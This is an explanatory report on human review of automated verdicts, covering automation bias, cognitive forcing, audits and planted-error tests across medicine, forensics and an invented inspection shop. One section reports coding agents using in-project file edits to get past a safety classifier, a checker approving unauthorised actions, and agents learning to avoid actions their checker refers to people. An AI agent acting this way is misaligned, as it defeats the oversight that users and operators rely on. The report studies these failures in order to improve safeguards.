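AI support reduced the number of readings by 44 percent and raised cancer detection by 29 percent, with almost no change in false positives. The final results, published in 2026, added interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. These cancers are the best available measure of what screening missed, and there were 12 percent fewer of them with AI support. The difference could be due to chance (the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more), but the result met the trial's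 goal of showing that the new procedure was not meaningfully worse.

The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. The trial's results so far do not show whether finding these cancers early saves lives or whether some grew so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

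MASAI is good evidence for a cautious form of selective referral. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI decided only which ones needed a second reader. The trial therefore gives no direct support to a shop that wants to release most parts with no human check. It also changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, so it can't separate the benefit of concentrating on high-risk cases from the benefit of the marks on the images.

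Interval cancers did not increase when a single radiologist read the low-risk mammograms. A radiologist who had already seen a reassuring score from the AI might have been expected to miss cancers, especially when they were very rare. If many had been missed, they should have turned up later as interval cancers. The result is encouraging, at least for an AI system as accurate as this one.

### Confident errors

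Selective referral depends on knowing which verdicts are doubtful, and the machine usually estimates this itself. An error that it makes with high confidence never reaches a person. In the invented shop, the 300 most doubtful parts include three of the five with missed cracks, and the other two go onto aircraft. A new coating that absorbs ultrasound could cause many more misses, because every cracked part it covered would get a clean scan and a confident verdict of "sound".

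The rules that decide which actions go to the checker can also leave a gap. Claude Code's designers let edits inside the project folder through without a check because developers can review and undo them later. Ji and colleagues found that agents used such edits to do what they would otherwise have done with a command, most often when the usual tool was missing. These edits bypassed the classifier, so even a perfect one would have missed them.

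Sometimes an automated checker detects a problem but approves the action anyway. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rates each action on how well the user has authorised it and how risky it is. In one run by Yang and colleagues, its checker gave 76 of 84 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating but still approved 16 of them. It rated the risk of those 16 as only medium, and nearly all of its stated reasons mentioned that the damage would be small or reversible. A designer could fix this fault by sending every action with a low authorisation rating to the user, whatever its risk.

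An organisation can also refer some cases to a person regardless of the machine's confidence. The shop could send the inspector every part with a new coating, every part from an aircraft that has had a hard landing, and every part whose failure would be catastrophic. These rules use information from outside the scan, so they can catch errors the scanner cannot flag. But they cover only the dangers someone has thought of.

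### Random audits

A random audit can, in principle, cover the rest. The shop thoroughly examines a random sample of the parts it would otherwise release without review, so every such part has a chance of being checked, however confident the scanner was. Unpredictable selection also helps against an opponent, such as an AI agent that has learned which actions its checker refers to a person and avoids them.

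The auditor should use a better method than the routine inspection. If the shop just adds random parts to the inspector's pile, nearly all of them will be sound, and the rare-target effect will return. A long run of sound parts does not make an X-ray less likely to show a crack, though it may make the person reading the X-ray less likely to report one. Audited parts could also give inspectors some of the practice with ordinary cases that selective referral takes away.

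Showing that an error is rare takes a large audit. If the shop X-rays a random 500 of the 9,407 parts it releases without review each year and finds no cracks, the true rate of cracked parts could still be as high as 0.6 percent. This follows from a statistical rule of thumb that finding no errors in *n* cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the rate is below the 0.008 percent threshold, the shop would need to X-ray about 37,500 parts, or four years' worth of released parts, and find no cracks.

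Audits are much better at revealing that something has gone badly wrong, especially if the shop aims them at whatever has changed. If 200 of the released parts have a new coating, and ten of these have cracks that the scanner passed, an audit of 500 parts spread evenly over the year's output would find at least one of the ten about 42 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent for an audit of 60 coated parts. The shop still needs some evenly spread audits to catch changes nobody noticed, such as a supplier switching alloys without telling the shop.

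Auditing 5 percent of the released parts can directly prevent only about 5 percent of the harm from hidden cracks. But when an audit finds a crack in a part that the system rated sound with high confidence, the shop's engineers can look for what that part has in common with others. They can then recall the remaining coated parts before the next one fails.

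## Choosing what the operator sees, and when

An inspector who receives a doubtful part can see the scanner's verdict before forming an opinion, after forming one, or not at all. People who see a wrong verdict first tend to judge worse than people who have not seen it. Whether judging first improves the final decision is less certain, because people can still change their minds after seeing the verdict.

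The table compares four common sequences. In the third, the two blind judgements may come from two people or from a person and the machine.

| Sequence | Cost | Errors it should catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator sees the machine's verdict, then confirms it | Least time per case | Verdicts that clash with something obvious | The verdict influences where the operator looks |
| The operator judges, sees the verdict and may revise (cognitive forcing) | A full judgement on every case, including the easy ones | Errors the operator could find unaided, and the operator's own slips | The operator may abandon a right answer or cling to a wrong one |
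| Two blind judgements, with disagreements sent to a third person | Two full judgements, plus a third for each disagreement | Errors that only one of the two makes | Errors that both make |
| A second reader checks the first result and knows what it was | A second person, but less time per case | Slips, and conclusions that do not follow from the recorded evidence | The second reader tends to repeat the first |

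### When the verdict comes first

The mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites shows how strongly a wrong verdict can influence people who see it before making their own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

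| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half of the time. The figures don't show how many of these mammograms they would have rated correctly without a suggestion. A rating that was off by one category also counted as wrong, though that is a smaller mistake than missing a cancer.

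Smaller studies also found that wrong AI output misled inexperienced readers more than experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on brain scans. When the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 percent of readings, down from 63 percent, while very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading output nearly halved junior radiology residents' accuracy on cancers, while advanced residents' accuracy held steady.

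But the independence that protects experts from a wrong verdict can also make them ignore a right one. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, had five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed valve. The AI flagged all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists recognised 79 percent of them alone and 84 percent with the AI's help, a gain that could be due to chance, and none of them followed the AI consistently. (The AI's maker is among the researchers' affiliations, and the AI also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases.)

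Showing the verdict first can work well when the machine is accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that screening in the MASAI trial caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent with standard double reading. The review also finds that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, which can't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The mammogram experiment is a fair guide to what happens when the machine is wrong, but it contains far more wrong verdicts than a radiologist would see in a good screening programme.

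### Verdicts that change which evidence people collect

An early verdict can also influence what the operator learns afterwards. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and the other half "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other.

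| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Share of "highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 70 | 68 |
| Effectiveness rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |
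| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to discover that the drug in the second experiment was useless. But the label encouraged them to treat the "highly sensitive" patients, so the average physician left only six or seven of those 30 untreated, too few for a clear comparison. They saw many recoveries after treatment and credited the drug. The evidence was easier to see in the other group, where they left about 19 patients untreated and about 13 of those recovered anyway, but they still rated the drug at 47.

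Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have behaved sensibly. They knew nothing about the disease, did not know how well the AI had been tested, and their profession trains people to follow established classifications. The researchers recruited them online and relied on their word that they were doctors. Deference could explain why they treated one group more often, but it is a weaker excuse for rating a useless drug as moderately effective after 60 patients.

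The inspection shop could make the same mistake. If inspectors use the magnifying lamp only on parts the scanner flags, they will find surface cracks only in those parts and conclude that the scanner is good at picking out cracked parts. The random audits provide a comparison because they include parts the scanner didn't flag.

### Where judging first has helped

Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this influence by having people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, one of the best-known tests of this approach, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people online a picture of a meal and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a substitute for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its advice immediately, with an explanation. Each of the others had to answer first, click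 to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the advice was wrong, participants with one of these three obstacles picked the right ingredient 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those who saw the advice immediately and 49 percent for those with no AI. The obstacles therefore prevented a little under half of the loss in accuracy from bad advice.

Across questions with right and wrong advice combined, the obstacles made almost no difference to accuracy (57 percent correct against 56), so they must have reduced it somewhat when the advice was right. The three obstacles also worked about equally well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slowing people down in general than for having them answer first.

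In the first experiment of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 members of the public read witness statements and judged whether a defendant was probably guilty. A fictitious AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. On the third case, 66 percent of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37 percent of those who judged after seeing it.

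Then the judgement-first group saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or modify it. Only 43 percent of their decisions were right at this step, against 34 percent for the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Few people in either group accepted the AI's answer outright. Some seem to have compromised by choosing "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong. On the two cases where the AI was right, only 35 percent of the judgement-first group got both right, against 63 percent of those who had seen the AI's assessment before judging.

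The first judgement was more accurate because it was independent, and much of that advantage disappeared when people could revise it.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The most direct test of cognitive forcing as a safeguard against a malfunction is *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, which Nadine Schlicker and colleagues published in November 2026. In the study, 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The recordings came with two visual displays of the sound, and participants could replay them as often as they liked.

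Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the verdict and classified it again. All had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate in validation, but its accuracy fell from 90 percent in the first ten recordings to 60, then 50, then 0. In the last ten, the display and the sound also came from different recordings, as an extra clue that something had broken.

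Participants' final answers were 81 percent correct in the first block and 58 percent in the last. In the first block they would have done better by copying the AI. In the later blocks their final answers were more accurate than the AI's but less accurate than the judgement-first group's initial answers, which stayed about equally accurate throughout. The judgement-first group could therefore classify the recordings but gave up some correct answers after seeing a wrong verdict from the AI.

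In the last block, where every AI verdict was wrong, the judgement-first group caught 52 percent of the errors and the verdict-first group caught 65 percent. The groups' patterns across the four blocks differed significantly. But by a simple comparison of the averages, a gap this large in the last block alone would arise by chance roughly 9 percent of the time if order made no difference. The experiment is good evidence that judging first did not help much here, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

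Afterwards, only 12.5 percent of participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5 percent said they had noticed a decline.

### Why forming a view first did not protect it

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the judgement-first group, participants' confidence in their initial answers fell over the session, although the answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI also fell, but later.

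A calculation with assumed figures shows why this was reasonable. Suppose a physician classifies 80 percent of recordings correctly, the AI really is right 96 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 22 percent of the recordings, and the AI will be right in about 86 percent of those disagreements. A physician who believes the 96 percent figure should usually defer to the AI.

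The physicians needed a sign that the figure no longer held, and the number of disagreements would have provided one. With the AI always wrong, the same physician would disagree with it on about eight recordings in ten instead of about two. People concentrating on one heart sound at a time may not keep count, but a judgement-first system records the data needed to do so. The hospital could set it to warn an engineer when disagreements become unusually common. Nobody appears to have tested this with physicians, and a milder malfunction would take longer to detect.

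The study has several limitations. Almost half of the participants had no professional experience, and none could examine a patient or read a medical history. The AI always deteriorated in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline in final answers, though the steady initial answers count against this. It is also unusual for an AI to be wrong every time, and this malfunction coincided with the mismatched display, so their effects are hard to separate.

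Ease of checking may partly explain why the earlier experiments had more favourable results than this one. In the meal task, anyone who looked at the plate could see that the AI had overlooked the bread or the rice, whereas a physician who hears a faint murmur has no quick way to settle the question. The stated accuracy may also matter. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw the prediction of a program described as 68 percent accurate. Participants changed only a minority of their predictions. No experiment has varied both factors together, so these explanations are still guesses.

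Judging first can also make people too reluctant to change their answers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who recorded their own answers first changed only about 5 percent of the answers that conflicted with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They followed its mistakes slightly less often than those who saw its output immediately, but also benefited slightly less when it was right. Both groups took about three minutes per image, so recording an answer first may add little time.

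These radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, which may explain why they held firm when the heart-sound participants did not. The screens also differed. The radiologists' first answers stood unless they went back to change them, while the heart-sound participants had to classify every recording a second time.

A shop that adopts cognitive forcing should therefore count the inspector's first answer as well as the second. If the inspector first records "cracked" and the scanner's verdict is "sound", the part can go straight to the second examination, even if the inspector changes the answer after seeing the verdict. This keeps the benefit of the independent judgement, but it sends more parts to the second examination, most of them sound.

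### A second reader who knows the answer

Organisations often add a second person when they don't fully trust the first. How much this helps depends on whether the second person knows the first result. Suppose two invented inspectors would each find half of the cracks in a pile, and their misses are unrelated. Working blind, they find 75 percent between them. If the second inspector sees that the first wrote "sound" and properly examines only one such part in five, the pair finds 55 percent. The shop pays two salaries for little more than one inspection. (If they tend to miss the same cracks, the blind pair also does worse, as the formula for shared errors shows.)

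The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) made an error of this kind in 2004. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed nearly 200 people, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. An FBI computer searched its database and produced 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner declared a match, and two more agreed. In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI still arrested Mayfield in May and held him for two weeks, until the Spanish police matched the print to another man.

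The US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2006. The two prints were unusually similar, which is a risk of searching a very large database for the closest match. After noticing the similarities, the examiners began to see features in the blurred print from Madrid that were only in Mayfield's. The examiner who verified the match knew that a colleague had already made it. A court-appointed expert who also agreed knew the FBI's conclusion, so the four opinions were far from independent.

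The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues then used the case to test how much such knowledge matters. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said that it was the pair from the Mayfield error. Only one examiner repeated the earlier conclusion. Three now said that the prints did not match, and one could not decide. Five people are too few to give a rate, but only the account given with the prints had changed.

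The FBI laboratory responded by introducing blind verification for some comparisons, in which the second examiner does not know what the first concluded. It also required examiners to record the features of the crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's. Recording the features first is a form of cognitive forcing, but the examiner commits to a description of the evidence instead of a verdict. Any later change to that description would be visible in the file.

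A 2011 test of 169 fingerprint examiners by Bradford Ulery and colleagues provides evidence for blind verification. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1 percent of comparisons between prints from different people, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5 percent of comparisons between prints from the same person. A second, independent examination would have caught all the false matches and most of the false exclusions. However, there were only a handful of false matches, and the examiners knew they were being tested. Blind verification also can't help when two prints are so alike that any competent examiner would confuse them.

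### Reviewing face-recognition matches

Face recognition creates the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the software picks out the people who look most like the target and a human then has to tell them apart. In 2015, David White and colleagues measured how well people do this, using a system that checked passport applications for fraud. Reviewers compared an applicant's photo with a list of similar faces and decided which, if any, showed the same person. They made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, so selection and training can help, though daily practice alone apparently does not.

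Review in the street can be harder still. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed trials of live face recognition by London's Metropolitan Police, in which officers had the chance to assess 42 matches. The officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14, almost two thirds, had been misidentified. The numbers are small, and a quick identity check is less harmful than two weeks in custody.

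John Howard and colleagues showed in 2020 how a previous answer influences such reviewers. Volunteers rated how similar two faces were, sometimes after seeing them labelled as the same person or different people. The label shifted their cut-off by about one step on the scale but did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. The effect was the same whether volunteers were told the label came from a computer or a person, so a colleague's answer can bias a reviewer as much as a machine's can. This is why it matters that the EU's rule requires two people to verify a biometric match separately.

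Even when the verdict is hidden, a reviewer can sometimes infer it from which cases are sent for review. If a laboratory sends only declared matches for verification, every verifier knows what the first examiner concluded. The inspection shop has the same problem because the scanner passed all 300 doubtful parts. The shop could mix them with the 293 parts that the scanner flagged and give the inspector all 593 without saying which are which. About one part in six would then have a crack, so the inspector would also get regular practice at finding cracks. The flagged parts would go to the second examination whatever the inspector decided, because a quick look should not be enough to clear them.

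At $20 a review, the extra parts would cost about $5,900 a year. An inspector who is used to finding cracks would probably also hold more sound parts. The shop would have to try the arrangement to find out whether it catches enough more cracks to justify the reviews and the extra holds.

### What to put on the screen

Designers have plenty of advice about confirmation screens and much less evidence. The table separates the two.

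| Screen choice | Tested or advised | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence beside the verdict | Advised | Participants in the heart-sound experiment had the recordings and still gave up correct answers |
| How uncertain the machine is | Tested, with mixed results | Ratings from other AI models helped physicians as part of a package; an AI's own confidence made no significant difference in the meal task |
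| A warning that the machine can be wrong | Tested in a simulation | Warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI |
| Context that the machine did not write | Partly tested | Clinical history slightly improved radiologists' accuracy, but they neglected it when they had an AI's prediction |
| A reason required for either answer | Advised | No direct comparison |
| No preselected "approve" | Advised | No direct comparison |

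Showing uncertainty had its best result in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial in which ChatGPT gave 72 physicians some wrong advice. Physicians who also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers who marked the answers did not know each physician's group.

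The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The heart-sound experiment gives some reason to think it was the traffic light. Operators can use a single accuracy figure to judge how much to trust the machine on average, but the figure becomes misleading if the machine's performance deteriorates. A rating for each case, like the traffic light, can show them when to look harder. Other AI models produced the rating, so it was also more like a second opinion than a self-assessment. The overall score doesn't show whether physicians rejected more of the wrong advice or made better use of the right advice.

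According to the radiology society RSNA, Dratsch also recommends showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammogram experiment tested none of these. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested warnings in three experiments with fictitious tissue samples and a biased AI. A warning is easy to add, but operators who see the same one on every case will probably stop reading it.

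Operators most need context from outside the machine when the machine also describes its own work. A developer who reads a coding agent's summary of a command relies on the agent to mention the dangerous part. The screen should show the command itself and what it would change, as reported by separate software. For the inspector, the equivalent is the logbook entry and the part on the bench. Since a machine's verdict can draw attention away from this context, it makes sense to show the context before the verdict, though this order has not been tested as a remedy.

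The people who will use the screen may also have useful ideas about its design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops in which participants checked an AI's grading of student tests and then designed a new screen for the task. Many began by checking every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades and the AI's known weaknesses, and they wanted the screen to show how the AI had reached its decisions. The workshops did not measure whether the new designs would help people catch more errors.

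Requiring a reason for both answers removes the penalty for disagreeing, but people can just enter a stock phrase such as "looks fine". It would be better to ask for an observation that only someone who had looked could make, such as the condition of the metal around the second bolt hole. If this takes 20 seconds per part, it adds just over three hours a year for 593 parts. But a developer who answers a hundred prompts a day would soon start entering meaningless answers.

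The two buttons should also take equal effort to use. The guilt experiment by Agudo and colleagues copied the layout of RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. "Confirm" took one click, while "modify" opened a list where the participant had to choose again. Officials who use RisCanvi reportedly disagree with it 3.2 percent of the time, although only about one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The layout may contribute to this but can't fully explain it, because only 17 percent of the experiment's participants, who used the same layout, accepted the wrong assessment. Equal buttons are still easy to provide. On the inspector's screen, neither answer should be preselected, both should take the same number of clicks, and closing the window should leave the part on hold.

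## Testing the confirmation step, and replacing it when it fails

An organisation can follow all of this advice and still have operators who catch almost none of the system's errors. To find out, it has to give them some wrong verdicts and count how many they correct. Many organisations rely instead on evidence that is easier to collect, such as approval rates, training certificates and a working stop button.

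Approval rates, training certificates and stop buttons don't show that operators catch errors. An inspector who agreed with every "sound" verdict from the invented shop's better scanner, without looking, would be right 99.95 percent of the time. A lower approval rate isn't reassuring either, because the inspector may be holding back the wrong parts. A certificate shows that someone took a course, but physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI still scored much lower when some of ChatGPT's advice was wrong. A stop button shows only that a person could stop the machine. The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe had a brake pedal but didn't brake in time to prevent the crash.

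### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test whether human oversight meets the AI Act's requirements. With a checklist, an auditor would check, for example, that the overseer has had adequate training, knows that people tend to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. In an empirical test, people would oversee the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed wrong outputs and overrode the ones they should have.

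A small company could complete the checklist cheaply, without hiring a psychologist. But a confirmation step could satisfy every item and still catch no errors. The list also has no clear end, since auditors could add items on the overseer's skills, the length of shifts and much else. The empirical test measures whether the step catches errors, but it needs people who know how to run experiments. Its results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear whether to repeat it after every software update or change of staff.

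Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by running a test when the checklist gives no clear result. But a clear result can also mislead, because a checklist can confirm that there is a stop button without showing whether people use it when they should. It would be better to use the checklist to reject steps that cannot work, such as one with no way to refuse, and then test every step that passes. Langer and colleagues also warn that an organisation can always defend its arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. This is harder to do if the organisation wrote down a pass mark before it saw the test results.

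DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of prEN 18229-3, a draft European standard on human oversight. Its table of contents lists one clause on awareness of automation bias and a separate one on testing for it. Testing goes further than a warning in the manual, but its effect will depend on what counts as a test. A count of the errors people caught would be far stronger evidence than a questionnaire about trust.

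The draft appeared in August 2026, and DIN took public comments until 7 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that allows AI standards to skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well, leaving the comments for the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, its first version could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out. A companion standard on quality management took effect for the AI Act on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) records that ISO/IEC 42105, which gives international guidance on oversight, also reached the draft stage.

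### A test with planted errors

A planted error is a known wrong verdict that the tester inserts into the operator's normal work. The invented shop could run a test as follows:

1. **Define the wrong verdicts that matter.** For the shop, these are parts that the scanner marks "sound" although they have a crack that could grow dangerous before the next inspection. The test should include each important kind of crack, because inspectors may be good at bolt holes and bad at coated surfaces.
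2. **Set a pass mark**, and name the person who must act if the step fails.
3. **Plant the errors in ordinary work**, at something close to their natural rarity, including at the ends of shifts. Inspectors should know that the shop plants errors, but not when.
4. **Make the planted errors harmless.** The shop's software should refuse to release a planted part whatever the inspector decides.
5. **Record the catch rate, the wrongful overrides and the time per part.**
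6. **Compare the result with the machine alone and the operator alone**, the two benchmarks for any step that is meant to reduce errors.

The shop planted only cracks that the scanner misses, so any catch by an inspector looks like an improvement over the scanner alone. The shop should therefore convert the results to real frequencies. If inspectors catch half of the planted cracks and wrongly hold 2 percent of sound parts, they will find about 1.5 cracks among the year's 300 doubtful parts and hold about six sound parts. To measure the operator alone, the shop can hide the scanner's verdict on a random half of the parts.

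The hardest requirement to meet is keeping planted errors as rare as real ones. About one doubtful part in 100 has a crack, so planting 60 errors at that rate would take 6,000 doubtful parts, or 20 years' worth. Planting them faster would make cracks more common than usual and inspectors more alert. The test is easier to run in the mixed pile of 593 flagged and doubtful parts, where about one in six already has a crack. Adding 30 planted parts a year would raise that to about one in five, and the shop would have its 60 results in two years.

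### Threat image projection

Many airports already test their baggage screeners with planted threats. In threat image projection, software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Screeners see threats more often and get regular feedback, and the airport can measure their performance. Under EU rules, many airports must retrain screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate, and those screeners have to pass a test before they go back to work.

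The method fails if screeners can recognise the inserted images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images from a European airport and considered 34 percent of them unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed the threat in an implausible place, for example a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners considered 65 percent of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8 percent of the images of bags.

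Screeners at that airport caught 88 percent of the projected threats. Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the figure probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. If screeners caught all of the unrealistic images, they must have caught about 82 percent of the others. They could catch an even smaller share of real threats, because smugglers try to hide them. The ratings may also understate how unrealistic the images were, since screeners could report only the flaws they consciously noticed, and few of them have seen a real bomb on an X-ray.

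The hit rate is more reliable for comparing screeners. Those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well on the certification test, so an airport can use hit rates to find its weaker screeners even if everyone's hit rate is somewhat too high.

Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend placing more of the threats in closed bags. Some still have to go in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop looking there. Airports can also prepare complete images of bags with threats and check them in advance, but this works only where the screener can't see the real bag.

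The invented shop has a similar problem, because cracks made in a workshop may look different from cracks that grew in flight. Before the test, it could show an inspector 20 parts with each kind of crack, in random order, and ask which cracks are artificial. Someone guessing would get 26 or more of the 40 right only about 4 percent of the time, so a score that high would suggest that the planted parts are recognisable.

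Airports also continue to project threat images indefinitely, so their screeners' results reflect normal working conditions. If the shop stops planting cracks after the test, cracks will become rarer again and the catch rate may fall below the measured rate.

### How many planted errors are enough

If inspectors catch all 60 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be above zero. Inspectors who miss 5 percent of errors on average would have a 4.6 percent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60, so the shop can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 5 percent.

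Now suppose the inspectors catch 45 of 50, or 90 percent. If their true miss rate were 20 percent, they would still miss five or fewer about 4.8 percent of the time, so the result supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 20 percent. A two-sided 95 percent confidence interval puts the catch rate between 78 and 97 percent. This test would not be enough if the shop wanted to be confident of meeting an 85 percent pass mark.

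| Planted errors caught | Observed miss rate | True miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0% | 26% |
| 45 of 50 | 10% | 20% |
| 59 of 60 | 2% | 8% |
| 60 of 60 | 0% | 5% |
| 300 of 300 | 0% | 1% |

These figures treat every planted error as an equally difficult, independent trial. A good team average can also hide a poor inspector. If six inspectors each face ten planted errors, and five of them catch everything while the sixth catches half, the team scores 92 percent. But ten errors are too few to judge one person. An inspector who catches 88 percent of errors in the long run would score below 80 percent about 11 percent of the time. The shop should plant more errors for an inspector with a poor score before it draws conclusions.

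Comparing two arrangements takes more planted errors than checking one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50 to 70 percent, the shop would need about 93 under each arrangement. It could pool results with other workshops that use the same scanner, or accept that it will detect only large differences.

Waiting for real errors would take much longer. The scanner misses about three cracks a year among the doubtful parts, so collecting 60 would take 20 years, and by then the shop would have replaced the scanner and most of the inspectors. The records could also make inspectors who caught only one in five of the scanner's missed cracks appear to have caught them all, because the shop may never learn of the cracks that both the scanner and the inspectors miss.

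### Losing the skill to check

Inspectors who pass the test this year may fail it in three years because, as Bainbridge argued, people's skills fade when a machine does most of their work. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The tool was on some days and off others, so the doctors still performed some examinations without it. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of examinations without AI (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage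 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something other than AI use may have contributed to the fall in detection rates. At the start of 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the fall. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The number of advanced adenomas (the more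 worrying kind) found per examination hardly changed.

Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who also urged caution about concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. Sánchez found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill through AI. Budzyń and colleagues later described their work as a way of generating hypotheses.

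A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no significant loss of skill after an AI tool was removed. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the tool, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before they had AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent after its removal, but the difference between the first and last periods disappeared after adjustment for other factors.

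Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may wear off once the tool is gone. Their study counted larger polyps, with size estimated by eye, so it could have missed a loss that affected only small ones. Their results are also too uncertain to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28 to roughly 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

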